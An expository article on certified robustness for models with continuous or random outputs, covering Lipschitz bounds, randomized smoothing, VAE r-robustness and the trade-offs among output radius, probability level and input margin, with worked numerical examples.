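# Certified robustness for models with continuous or random outputs

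## What does a robustness certificate promise?

Certified robustness is the study of provable limits on how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. Researchers developed it mainly for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed list of classes. For a given photograph, a certificate guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the pixels will alter the predicted label. Other models need a different guarantee because they output a number, as in regression, or an image, or draw their output at random. The definitions of that guarantee still rely on classifier theory, especially on an inequality about Lipschitz constants and another about Gaussian noise.

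### Attacks and certificates

A perturbation (δ) is a change added to an input. Its size here is its Euclidean length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. In an image, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

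An attack is a search for a perturbation, within some size limit, that changes the output in the way the attacker wants. Most attacks use the same gradient calculations as training, but adjust the input instead of the model's weights. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see.

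Surviving known attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because a failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial input. Adversarial training, the most successful empirical defence, runs an attack during training and teaches the model to label the altered inputs correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the attack only approximates the worst perturbation, the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the result carries no guarantee. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) traces one sequence in which new attacks overcame earlier defences. Adversarial training countered attacks that took a single gradient step, researchers responded with attacks that took several, defensive distillation countered those, and new attacks then defeated distillation.

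A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the output in a forbidden way. For a classifier, the forbidden change is a different predicted class, and the certified radius is the perturbation size up to which the class is proved to stay the same. The proof covers every perturbation inside the radius, including those that no existing attack would find.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.5, that distance is between 0.5 and 0.8. A small certified radius can therefore mean that the model is fragile or only that the proof is loose. For this reason, Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A heavily trained network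 may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance to its decision boundary, which may be tiny.

A classifier's certificate, too, guarantees only stability. If the predicted class is wrong, the certificate proves that the model predicts the same wrong class throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, so a certificate can't be used to distinguish clean inputs from tampered ones. Researchers partly address this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. This measure requires the true labels, which are known for a test set but not for a new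 input in deployment.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then for every input x and every perturbation δ

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

If L = 3, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The inequality does not involve classes, so it carries over easily to models that output numbers or images.

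For a classifier it takes one more step to get a certificate. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score, so a perturbation changes the prediction only by closing the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, the gap shrinks by at most √2·L for each unit of perturbation length (the √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises). The prediction is therefore safe up to a radius of

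gap / (√2·L).

A gap of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.35 when L = 1 but only 0.0035 when L = 100, so the gap alone does not determine the radius.

Finding a useful L is the hard part. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, which are easy to compute. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The product is a valid bound but usually far larger than the true constant, because the directions that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next layer stretches most. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each, for example, give a bound of 1,024. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has constant 1, often by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, so that the product is also 1. The standard attention layer of transformer models has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method does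 not apply to those models unless someone redesigns the layer.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. These certificates are deterministic, and each requires a single pass through the network.

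### What a shift does to Gaussian noise

The other tool needs no Lipschitz constant and no knowledge of the model's internals. Take any yes/no property of an input, for example "the classifier labels this a cat". Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, and let p be the probability that the noisy input has the property. Now move the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, a shift of length d. The probability that the property holds is then at least

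Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. A matching upper bound has a plus sign in place of the minus.

To see why, we can treat the property as the region of input space where the answer is yes. Many regions have probability p under the original noise, and we want the one whose probability falls most when the noise shifts by δ. The shift makes some points more likely and others less likely, and the ratio of new to old density depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ. We can therefore build the region that loses most by starting where this ratio is lowest, at the far end opposite to the shift, and adding points inwards until their total probability under the original noise is p. This gives a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Statisticians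 call this greedy argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

For a half-space, the calculation is one-dimensional, whatever the number of pixels. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre, measured forward along δ. The shift moves the centre d closer to the boundary, leaving it Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ standard deviations away. The half-space therefore has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) after the shift, and every other region that had probability p before the shift has at least this probability after it.

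The guarantee weakens as the shift gets longer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the probability is at least 0.91 after a shift of length 0.25 and at least 0.63 after a shift of length 0.5.

The bound requires the region to be the same before and after the shift. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows how systems can break this requirement by discarding some noisy copies of the input, such as those on which the classifier is unsure, and counting votes only among the rest. If 90% of the copies are discarded and one class wins 90% of the remaining votes, the fixed event "kept, and given this class" has a probability of only 0.09. The class's share of the votes is this probability divided by the probability of being kept, which also changes as the centre of the noise moves. In the paper's one-dimensional example with σ = 1, a class holds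 57.6% of the surviving votes. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19 for that share, but the label flips at a distance of 0.1.

### From the shift bound to a certificate

Randomised smoothing turns the bound into a certificate. It takes any classifier as a base model and builds a smoothed model, which predicts the class the base model returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ (the smoothing noise) is added to the input. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed this as a provable defence. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues proved a tight one, which later work builds on.

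The derivation takes two lines once the shift bound is in hand. Suppose the base model returns the top class with probability p > 1/2 under noise centred on x. After a perturbation of length d, the probability of that class is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds 1/2, and since Φ(0) = 1/2, that means Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ > 0, or

d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the top-class probability. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. If we have a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's probability, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which equals σΦ⁻¹(p) when q = 1 − p and is larger when q is smaller.

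The theorem holds for any base model, including a random one. These probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the half-space classifier could have produced them, and its smoothed version changes class just beyond the radius. Real networks are not half-spaces, so their smoothed predictions usually stay the same somewhat beyond the certified radius. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found a class-changing perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the inputs they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%.

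*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves the same guarantee in a way that connects the two tools. Write p(x) for the probability of a class under noise centred on x. The shift bound and its upper counterpart imply that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most d/σ over a distance d, so this function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however irregular the base model is. The noise provides the smoothness that Lipschitz networks have to build in layer by layer.

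In practice nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They run the base model on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower limit for p, and put that limit into the formula. If the limit does not exceed 1/2, the procedure abstains. Because the limit depends on random samples, the certificate can be wrong. They set the confidence level at 99.9%, so the chance of drawing samples that produce a false radius is at most 0.1%. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even when every copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples. Certifying one ImageNet picture took them 110 seconds.

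Their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% by training the base model against attacks on the smoothed model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71% with off-the-shelf models, using a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. At larger radii, smoothing gives much higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz networks. The 2019 classifiers already reached 37% at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt.

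Choosing σ remains a compromise, since more noise allows larger radii but makes inputs harder for the base model to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on ImageNet with one pretrained system. With σ = 0.5, it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2. With σ = 1, it certified 47.8% at radius 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2. Their method picks σ separately for each input and, after fine-tuning, certified 60.6% and 17.0%, a little below the better fixed setting at each radius but usable across the whole range. Other researchers have extended smoothing to models that are not classifiers.

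### The variational autoencoder

Much of the theory for continuous and random outputs comes from work on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses an input into a short random code and rebuilds the input from it. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) and *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) both study the usual VAE design, described below.

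1. A neural network, the encoder, maps the input x to two lists of numbers: a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x). Together they describe a Gaussian distribution over codes. (The letter s keeps the encoder's standard deviation apart from the smoothing noise σ.)
2. The model draws a code from that distribution, the latent sample z = μ(x) + η ∘ s(x). Here η is a list of independent standard normal draws, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
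3. A second network, the decoder g, maps the latent sample to an output g(z), the reconstruction. The decoder adds no randomness of its own.

If a two-number code has mean (1.0, −0.5) and standard deviation (0.1, 0.2), the draw η = (0.5, −1) gives the latent sample (1.05, −0.7). Another run on the same input draws a different η, so the decoder produces a slightly different picture.

Training rewards reconstructions that match the input and penalises encoder distributions that are far from the prior, a fixed reference distribution over codes.

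An attacker typically wants the reconstruction to resemble a different image that the attacker has chosen. The most effective method that Barrett and colleagues describe attacks the code by searching for a small perturbation that makes the encoder's distribution for the altered input match its distribution for the target image. The decoder then produces a reconstruction that resembles the target. These attacks also matter outside the VAE, because engineers have used VAEs to defend classifiers and have fed their codes to other systems.

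Unlike ordinary classifiers, the VAE also has Gaussian noise built in, which it adds when it samples the latent code. Perturbing the input mainly shifts the mean of that noise, μ(x), so Camuto and colleagues could reuse the half-space argument in the latent space.

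## Why can continuous or random outputs not be required to stay constant?

A classifier's certificate requires the output to stay constant. Camuto and colleagues found two problems when they looked for a similar guarantee for the VAE. A VAE's reconstruction is continuous, so any perturbation of the input changes it slightly, with no sudden step comparable to a change of class. The reconstruction is also random, so two runs on the same photograph give different pictures. Barrett and colleagues concluded that definitions based on constant outputs, including those of Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues, do not work for VAEs.

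Continuous outputs are easier to handle than random ones because the guarantee only has to limit how much the output changes. For random outputs, the guarantee must also include a probability.

### Flat functions and continuous scores

The simplest continuous model is a linear regression, f(x) = w·x, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, which is zero only if δ is perpendicular to w. An attacker can always find an arbitrarily small δ that is not perpendicular to w, so the radius within which the output stays constant is zero at every input. The same is true of any smooth model wherever its gradient is not zero, because a small step along the gradient changes the output.

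Perpendicular perturbations do not change the output, so Camuto and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that any perturbation does. Barrett and colleagues write "almost surely", which is more accurate because a perturbation drawn at random has probability zero of being exactly perpendicular.

Some continuous functions have flat stretches. An age estimator that replaces negative estimates with 0 is constant wherever the raw estimate is below zero. Zhang and Frank (2026) use two such functions as test cases in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*. One is flat up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, and the other has a low plateau and a high plateau with a narrow slope between them. For an input on a flat stretch, the distance to the nearest edge is a valid certified radius.

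Constant output is a poor requirement for models in general, because a model whose output stays constant around most inputs ignores most of the differences between them. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, note that in regression the true answer usually changes with the input, so a model that responds less than the true function does has not yet learned that function.

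A classifier's scores are continuous, like a regression output, and a perturbation changes them too. Brau and colleagues explain that the jumps in a classifier's output come only from the last step, which picks the class with the highest score. Because this step discards the scores, the output stays constant when they change, as long as the same class still scores highest.

A classifier's output can't be required to stay constant once it includes confidence scores. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a two-class model that assigns the same class to 95% of the noisy copies of an image, but with very low confidence each time. Randomised smoothing certifies the class up to a radius of 1.64σ, because a prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. That certificate gives no information about the confidence,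 so Kumar and colleagues separately prove that the average score stays above a chosen threshold, which is a weaker requirement than staying constant.

Object detectors output a discrete label for each object and continuous coordinates for a box around it. The certificate in *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) requires the label to stay the same but lets each coordinate move between a lower and an upper limit. A box passes if every box within those limits overlaps the true one by at least a set amount.

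### Cutting the output into bins

A classifier's output can stay constant when the input changes slightly because it reports only a class. We could treat a continuous output the same way by dividing its range into bins, reporting only the bin, and certifying it like any other class.

Engineers already use bins to make regression models more accurate. In *Deep Ordinal Regression with Label Diversity*, Berg, Oskarsson and O'Connor (2020) trained an age estimator on photographs of people aged 21 to 60, partly by sorting the ages into five-year groups such as 21–25. They point out that the choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary. Narrow bins leave few training examples in each, while wide ones lose precision. Their final estimate averages over the bins and is continuous again, so certifying a bin would mean reporting the bin itself instead of the average.

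This repair gives small certified radii to estimates near a bin edge. Suppose an age estimator has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so a perturbation of length 1 moves the estimate by at most two years, and the bins have edges at 20, 25, 30 and so on. The reported bin stays the same until the estimate reaches an edge, so the certified radius is the distance to the nearest edge divided by 2. An estimate of 22.5 is 2.5 years from either edge and gets a radius of 1.25, while an estimate of 24.9 gets a radius of only 0.05.

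The model is no more fragile at 24.9 than at 22.5. A move from 24.9 to 25.1 could break the certificate, even though it is harmless for almost any purpose. A move from 20.1 to 24.9 is 24 times as large but doesn't count as a change.

However the bins are chosen, if a continuous estimate ranges over more than one bin, some inputs land exactly on an edge, where the radius is zero. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a kind of classifier that declines to answer whenever the input is within a set distance of a decision boundary. With binned ages, it would give no answer for anyone whose estimate is close enough to 25.

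With wider bins, fewer estimates lie near an edge. If the estimates are spread evenly, 20% of them lie within half a year of an edge when the bins are five years wide, and 5% when the bins are twenty years wide. But wider bins give a weaker guarantee, because an estimate can move by almost twenty years without leaving a twenty-year bin.

Binning the brightness of each pixel rarely keeps an image constant, because every pixel has to stay in its bin. If a perturbation can move every brightness in a 784-pixel image by a tenth of a bin's width, each pixel has an 80% chance of being far enough from both edges of its bin. If the pixels were independent, the chance that all 784 are far enough would be 0.8⁷⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10⁷⁶.

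*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) offers a partial solution. Its method was designed for ordinary classifiers, where some changes of class matter less than others (mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is an understandable error). The user lists groups of classes that the model is allowed to confuse with one another. An input passes if, for some number k, the k highest-scoring classes remain the same set under every allowed perturbation and all belong to one group.

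We can apply this to ages by treating each pair of neighbouring bins as a group. We assume that the model scores a bin more highly the closer its centre is to the estimate. At 24.9 the top two bins are 20–25 and 25–30, and they remain so until the estimate reaches 22.5 or 27.5, so the radius grows from 0.05 to 1.2. The smallest radius is now 0.625, for estimates halfway between a bin's centre and its edge, such as 23.75. However, the certificate may cover a ten-year range instead of a five-year one.

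Fixed limits are the right choice when crossing them has a consequence. If a shop asks for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25, a change in estimated age from 24.9 to 25.1 affects how the shop treats the customer, so a certificate should rule it out. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) certifies such a limit against attackers who tamper with the training data. The model's prediction is the median of many votes, and the certificate gives a number of training examples that an attacker can alter without pushing the median past a chosen threshold. When no particular age matters, we can set the limits at equal distances on either side of the model's estimate.

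### A tolerance on the change

Nguyen and Raff put this in a single inequality. A stable regression model should satisfy

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ r

for small perturbations δ, where r is the largest acceptable change in the output. (They write ε for this limit, but here r is the output radius and ε is always a probability.) Setting r = 0 brings back the demand for constancy. The inequality even covers classifiers, if we define the distance between two outputs as 0 when the classes match and 1 when they differ. Any r below 1 then means that the class must not change.

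A Lipschitz constant turns the inequality into a certificate in one step. The output moves by at most L‖δ‖, so it stays within r for every perturbation of length up to

r / L.

With L = 2 and a tolerance of 2.5 years, every estimate, including 24.9, has a certified radius of at least 1.25. There are no edges, so the size of the radius no longer depends on where the estimate falls.

Nguyen and Raff used the inequality to design a training penalty, not to certify anything. The penalty averages the output changes over random perturbations, so it doesn't limit the largest one. Its tolerance varies from input to input. For each training example, they find the nearest other example, and the penalty ignores any output change smaller than the difference between the two labels. One of their datasets contains house prices in different parts of Boston. If the two most similar areas had typical prices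 of $20,000 and $21,000, the penalty would ignore changes of up to $1,000. The idea is that the true function seems to vary by about that much near that input, so the model should be free to do the same.

In 2018, researchers did not see how to extend the provable defences for classifiers to regression, because those defences relied on the prediction not changing at all. Researchers have since done so by certifying that the output stays within a set tolerance. Zhang and Frank smoothed an existing age estimator by averaging its estimates over noisy copies of each photograph, and allowed the average to change by up to six years. On 100 photographs, their best method reached a mean certified radius of 2.15, although the statistical limits behind that figure are approximate.

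The inequality also extends beyond single numbers. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) write in *Center Smoothing* that robustness has no obvious meaning when a model outputs an image, a text or a set. They replace the absolute difference with a distance d that suits the output, such as how little two boxes overlap, and bound d(f(x), f(x + δ)). They calculate how far the output can move under a perturbation of fixed size, while Zhang and Frank fix the tolerance and calculate the radius.

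### Random outputs

All of this assumes that f(x) is a single fixed output. If the age estimator instead adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of two years to every answer, two runs on the same photograph differ by more than 2.5 years 38% of the time, so the inequality often fails even when the input is unchanged. Raising the tolerance to six years cuts the failures to 3.4%, but no finite tolerance eliminates them, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

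The difficulty is worse for the VAE because its encoder adds Gaussian noise to the code, so any input can in principle lead to any code, though nearly all of them are extremely improbable. For the inequality to hold with certainty, r would have to be as large as the distance between the two most different pictures that the decoder can produce. That distance is the same for every input and every perturbation, so a tolerance this large does not measure robustness.

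Barrett and colleagues keep the VAE's sampling step when the model is in use, because they argue that a system built on the VAE may depend on that step for its own robustness. Switching the noise off and always decoding the mean code μ(x) would make the reconstruction a fixed function of the input, so a certificate would only need to allow a tolerance. But that certificate would not cover the model with sampling.

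Averaging over many runs also removes most of the randomness, but the average can be a bad prediction. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts the path of another car at a junction. The car may turn left straight away or wait for traffic to pass, and a good model predicts each path some of the time. The average of the two is a path the car wouldn't take in either case. A tolerance wide enough to include both paths would also include the useless ones between them. Here the variation between runs is part of the prediction, so a definition of robustness has to allow it. The paper does this by certifying a minimum probability that the output lands in one of several separate regions, for instance one around each path.

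Camuto and colleagues had already defined a criterion for the VAE that they describe as a probabilistic analogue of Nguyen and Raff's. It keeps the tolerance r, but the output change only has to stay within r with high enough probability.

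## What do the output radius, the probability level and the input margin say?

Camuto and colleagues call their criterion r-robustness. Take a model f with a random, continuous output, an input x, a perturbation δ and an output radius r > 0. The model is r-robust to δ at x if

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ > r).

If the model is run once on the altered input and once on the original, the two outputs must be more likely to lie within r of each other than further apart. The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as requiring the probability that the outputs lie within r of each other to exceed 0.5. The definition allows any norm as the measure of distance, but Camuto and colleagues use the Euclidean norm for both inputs and outputs.

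A model can be r-robust and still exceed the tolerance in almost half of its runs. Where that is too often, we can raise the threshold. Camuto and colleagues mention a general version that replaces 0.5 with any level m, and they call 1 − m the allowable risk. Barrett and colleagues make this version their main definition and write the probability level as ε. For r > 0 and 0 ≤ ε < 1, a model is (r, ε)-robust to δ at x if

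P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ε.

They call the left-hand side the r-robustness probability. It depends on the model, the input, the perturbation and r, but not on ε, so its value determines for every ε whether the model is (r, ε)-robust to that perturbation. If it is 0.93, the model is (r, 0.5)-robust and (r, 0.9)-robust but not (r, 0.95)-robust.

For the noisy age estimator with a tolerance of 2.5 years, the r-robustness probability is 0.62 without any attack. That is enough for ε = 0.5 but not for ε = 0.9. With a tolerance of six years, the probability is 0.97, which is enough for both.

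### From one perturbation to all short ones

Both definitions concern a single perturbation, whereas an attacker can choose among infinitely many. The input margin extends the guarantee to all of them up to a certain size. In the form that Barrett and colleagues use, a number R is an input margin at x, for a given r and ε, if

‖δ‖ < R ⟹ P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ε.

The guarantee is that, for every perturbation shorter than R, the output changes by more than r with probability below 1 − ε over the model's random draws. At ε = 0.9, even an attacker who knows the model perfectly and picks the most damaging perturbation within that limit has less than a 10% chance of changing the output by more than r.

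An input margin applies to a single input and can be large for one photograph and small for another. Camuto and colleagues suggest averaging it over the data to score a whole model. This average helps compare models, but it is not a guarantee for any particular input.

### A one-dimensional example

For a very simple model we can compute the margin exactly. Let

f(x) = 2x + 0.1η,

where η is a standard normal draw, made afresh and independently for each run. Without the noise, the model would have a Lipschitz constant of 2.

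1. Write η′ for the draw in the run on the altered input. The output change is f(x + δ) − f(x) = 2δ + 0.1(η′ − η). The input x cancels, so the margin is the same everywhere.
2. The difference of two independent standard normal draws is normal with variance 2. The output change is therefore normal with mean 2δ and standard deviation 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141.
3. The r-robustness probability is the chance that this normal variable lands between −r and r, which is Φ((r − 2δ)/0.141) − Φ((−r − 2δ)/0.141).
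4. This probability is highest at δ = 0 and falls steadily as δ moves away in either direction. We therefore only need the positive δ at which it drops to ε, because every shorter perturbation does better.

Take r = 0.5. The subtracted term is the chance that the output change falls below −0.5, which is about one in a million or less in the cases below, so we can drop it. Setting the remaining term equal to ε and solving for δ gives

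R ≈ (r − 0.141 × Φ⁻¹(ε)) / 2.

- At ε = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(ε) is 0, and the margin is 0.5/2 = 0.25.
- At ε = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(ε) is 1.282, and the margin is (0.5 − 0.181)/2, or about 0.16.
- At ε = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(ε) is 2.326, and the margin is (0.5 − 0.329)/2, or about 0.0855.

If the tolerance is reduced to r = 0.2 and ε stays at 0.9, there is no positive margin. Even with no perturbation, the full expression is Φ(1.414) − Φ(−1.414) = 0.921 − 0.079, or 0.84. The noise alone therefore pushes the output outside the tolerance 16% of the time, when the definition allows less than 10%. The short formula wrongly gives a margin of 0.009 because the term we dropped is no longer negligible.

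The same calculation for other values gives the following margins:

| Output radius r | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | none | none |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.06 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

### When there is no margin

A margin R can be positive only if the model meets the condition at δ = 0, since the zero perturbation is shorter than any positive R. Camuto and colleagues therefore assume this in their theorem about the VAE's margin. The same limit applies to the regression certificate in *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024), which concerns the probability that an output lands in a region the user accepts. If that probability is too low on noisy copies of the unattacked input, their formula gives no positive radius.

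The model's own noise therefore sets a minimum r for each ε. In the one-dimensional example, the minimum is 0.10 at ε = 0.5, 0.23 at ε = 0.9 and 0.36 at ε = 0.99. The noise also sets a maximum ε for each r. At r = 0.5, the unperturbed probability is 0.9996, so there is no input margin at ε = 0.9999.

For the VAE, Camuto and colleagues measured the smallest r that captures half of a trained model's reconstructions of an unaltered input. This r rose when they increased the encoder's standard deviation. They also derive a formula for small encoder noise, under which r must exceed √(2V), where V is the sum of the output values' variances.

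They describe this as a necessary condition, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a given multiple of its average. It shows that any r above √(2V) captures more than half of the reconstructions, but smaller values may do so too. For a linear decoder with a single output and normal noise of standard deviation s, the formula gives r > 1.41s. But 68% of outputs fall within s of the centre, so r = s is enough. A user who treats the formula as a minimum will choose a looser tolerance than necessary.

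### "If and only if" or one-way

Camuto and colleagues define the margin more strongly than Barrett and colleagues do. Their version is two-way:

‖δ‖ < R ⟺ the output change is at most r with probability above 0.5.

They measure the change from one fixed reconstruction, decoded from the mean code, whereas Barrett and colleagues compare two random reconstructions. The two-way version adds that every perturbation of length R or more must fail. This is true in the one-dimensional example, where robustness depends only on the length of δ and a longer δ is always worse.

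It stops being true as soon as we add a second input that the model ignores:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 0.1η.

With r = 0.5 again, the model is r-robust to the perturbation (0, 10), which has length 10 and does not affect the output. It is not r-robust to (0.3, 0), which shifts the mean output by 0.6, because the change stays within 0.5 only 24% of the time. Under the two-way definition, R would have to be greater than 10 for the first perturbation and at most 0.3 for the second, so no R works. A two-way margin exists only if the harmless perturbations are exactly those below some length. We can't expect that of an image model, which responds far more to some changes than to others of the same size.

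The one-way definition avoids this problem, but many numbers satisfy it. If 0.16 is an input margin, so is 0.1. R = 0 is an input margin for every model, because no perturbation is shorter than 0. Saying that a model "has an input margin" without giving its size is therefore uninformative, and a small stated margin does not show that the model is fragile.

Cohen and colleagues similarly distinguish between exact and conservative certification methods for classifiers. An exact method determines whether a harmful perturbation of a given size exists. A conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when the input is safe. A one-way margin is a conservative certificate because it doesn't establish what happens at R and beyond.

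Barrett and colleagues nevertheless write of "the" margin and prove lower bounds on it. This makes sense if they mean the largest number that satisfies the one-way definition. Every perturbation shorter than that number is safe, and any larger limit would allow at least one unsafe perturbation. The two-way definition was presumably meant to capture this. The theorem of Camuto and colleagues is also a lower bound, and it is natural to read it the same way. In their work on regression, Zhang and Frank avoid the ambiguity by stating that they want the largest radius for which the output stays within tolerance.

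It therefore matters whether a paper's reported input margin is a proved lower bound or an estimate of the largest margin, because the same model can have a proved bound of 0.1 and a largest margin of 0.16. The values in the one-dimensional example are largest margins, which we could compute only because the model is simple.

### How the three quantities trade off

Increasing r enlarges the largest margin or leaves it unchanged, because any change within the old tolerance is also within the new one. Increasing ε shrinks the largest margin or leaves it unchanged. Barrett and colleagues therefore call the criterion stricter when r is smaller and ε is larger. A user can make it as strict as the application demands, but the model may then have no margin left.

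In the one-dimensional example we can rewrite the short formula as

R ≈ r/2 − 0.071 × Φ⁻¹(ε).

The term r/2 is the radius that the Lipschitz constant would give for a model without noise. The rest is a deduction for the noise, and this deduction grows with the probability level. At ε = 0.5 the deduction is zero. A perturbation of 0.25 moves the centre of the output change to the edge of the tolerance, and the noise then pushes the change past the edge about half of the time. The radius at ε = 0.5 matches the noise-free radius only for a single output with symmetric noise. With many outputs, noise in any of them adds to the distance, so fewer than half of the draws stay within r when the centre is at the edge.

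Below ε = 0.5 the deduction turns negative and increases the margin. At ε = 0.1 the margin is 0.34, more than the model would have without any noise. But this margin includes perturbations of length 0.3, which push the output outside the tolerance 76% of the time. Few users would call that robust, which is a good reason not to set ε below 0.5.

We can fix any two of the three quantities and look for the third, and the published theorems differ in which two they fix. The margin theorems for the VAE fix r and ε and bound R. Barrett and colleagues also prove a theorem that fixes r and the length of the perturbation and bounds the r-robustness probability from below. In the one-dimensional example with r = 0.5, that probability is at least 0.98 for every perturbation up to length 0.1. Kumar and Goldstein look for the output tolerance r. If we fix R = 0.1 and ε = 0.9 in the example, the smallest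 r that works is 0.38.

### The extremes

For a deterministic model the probability level has no effect. The output change under a given perturbation is either within r or not, so the r-robustness probability is 1 or 0, and every ε from 0 up to (but not including) 1 leads to the same verdict. The definition then reduces to the inequality of Nguyen and Raff, and letting r shrink to 0 restores the constant-output requirement. (Formally this is a limiting case, since the definitions assume r > 0.)

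For a random continuous output, no perturbation passes when r = 0, not even δ = 0. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution coincide with probability zero, which does not exceed any permitted ε.

As ε approaches 1, the guarantee approaches a worst-case bound that holds for every draw and every perturbation. The definition excludes ε = 1 because no probability can exceed 1. But if the output change stays within r with certainty, the model is (r, ε)-robust for every ε below 1. This can happen when the noise is bounded. If η in the example were uniform between −1 and 1 instead of normal, the noise could add at most 0.2 to the output change, and a tolerance of 0.5 would hold with certainty for every perturbation up to length 0.15.

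With normal noise, no finite tolerance gives certainty, but a moderate one can give a very high probability. To keep a margin of 0.1 in the original example, r has to be 0.38 at ε = 0.9, 0.53 at ε = 0.99 and 0.87 at ε = 0.999999. Cutting the permitted failure rate from one in ten to one in a million takes a tolerance only 2.3 times as large. The increase is this small because the tails of the normal distribution thin out quickly, and noise with heavier tails would need a much larger one.

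At the other end, ε = 0 requires only a nonzero chance that the output change stays within r. Normal noise always leaves such a chance, however small, so every perturbation in the example passes and the margin is infinite.

### The same symbols in different papers

Papers on these guarantees use the same few letters for different things. In Barrett and colleagues' term "(r, 0.5)-robust", 0.5 is a probability. A reader could take the term to mean robust against perturbations of length 0.5, because much of the work on classifiers uses ε for the size of the attack. The letter R can also mislead, because Kumar and Goldstein use it for a distance between outputs.

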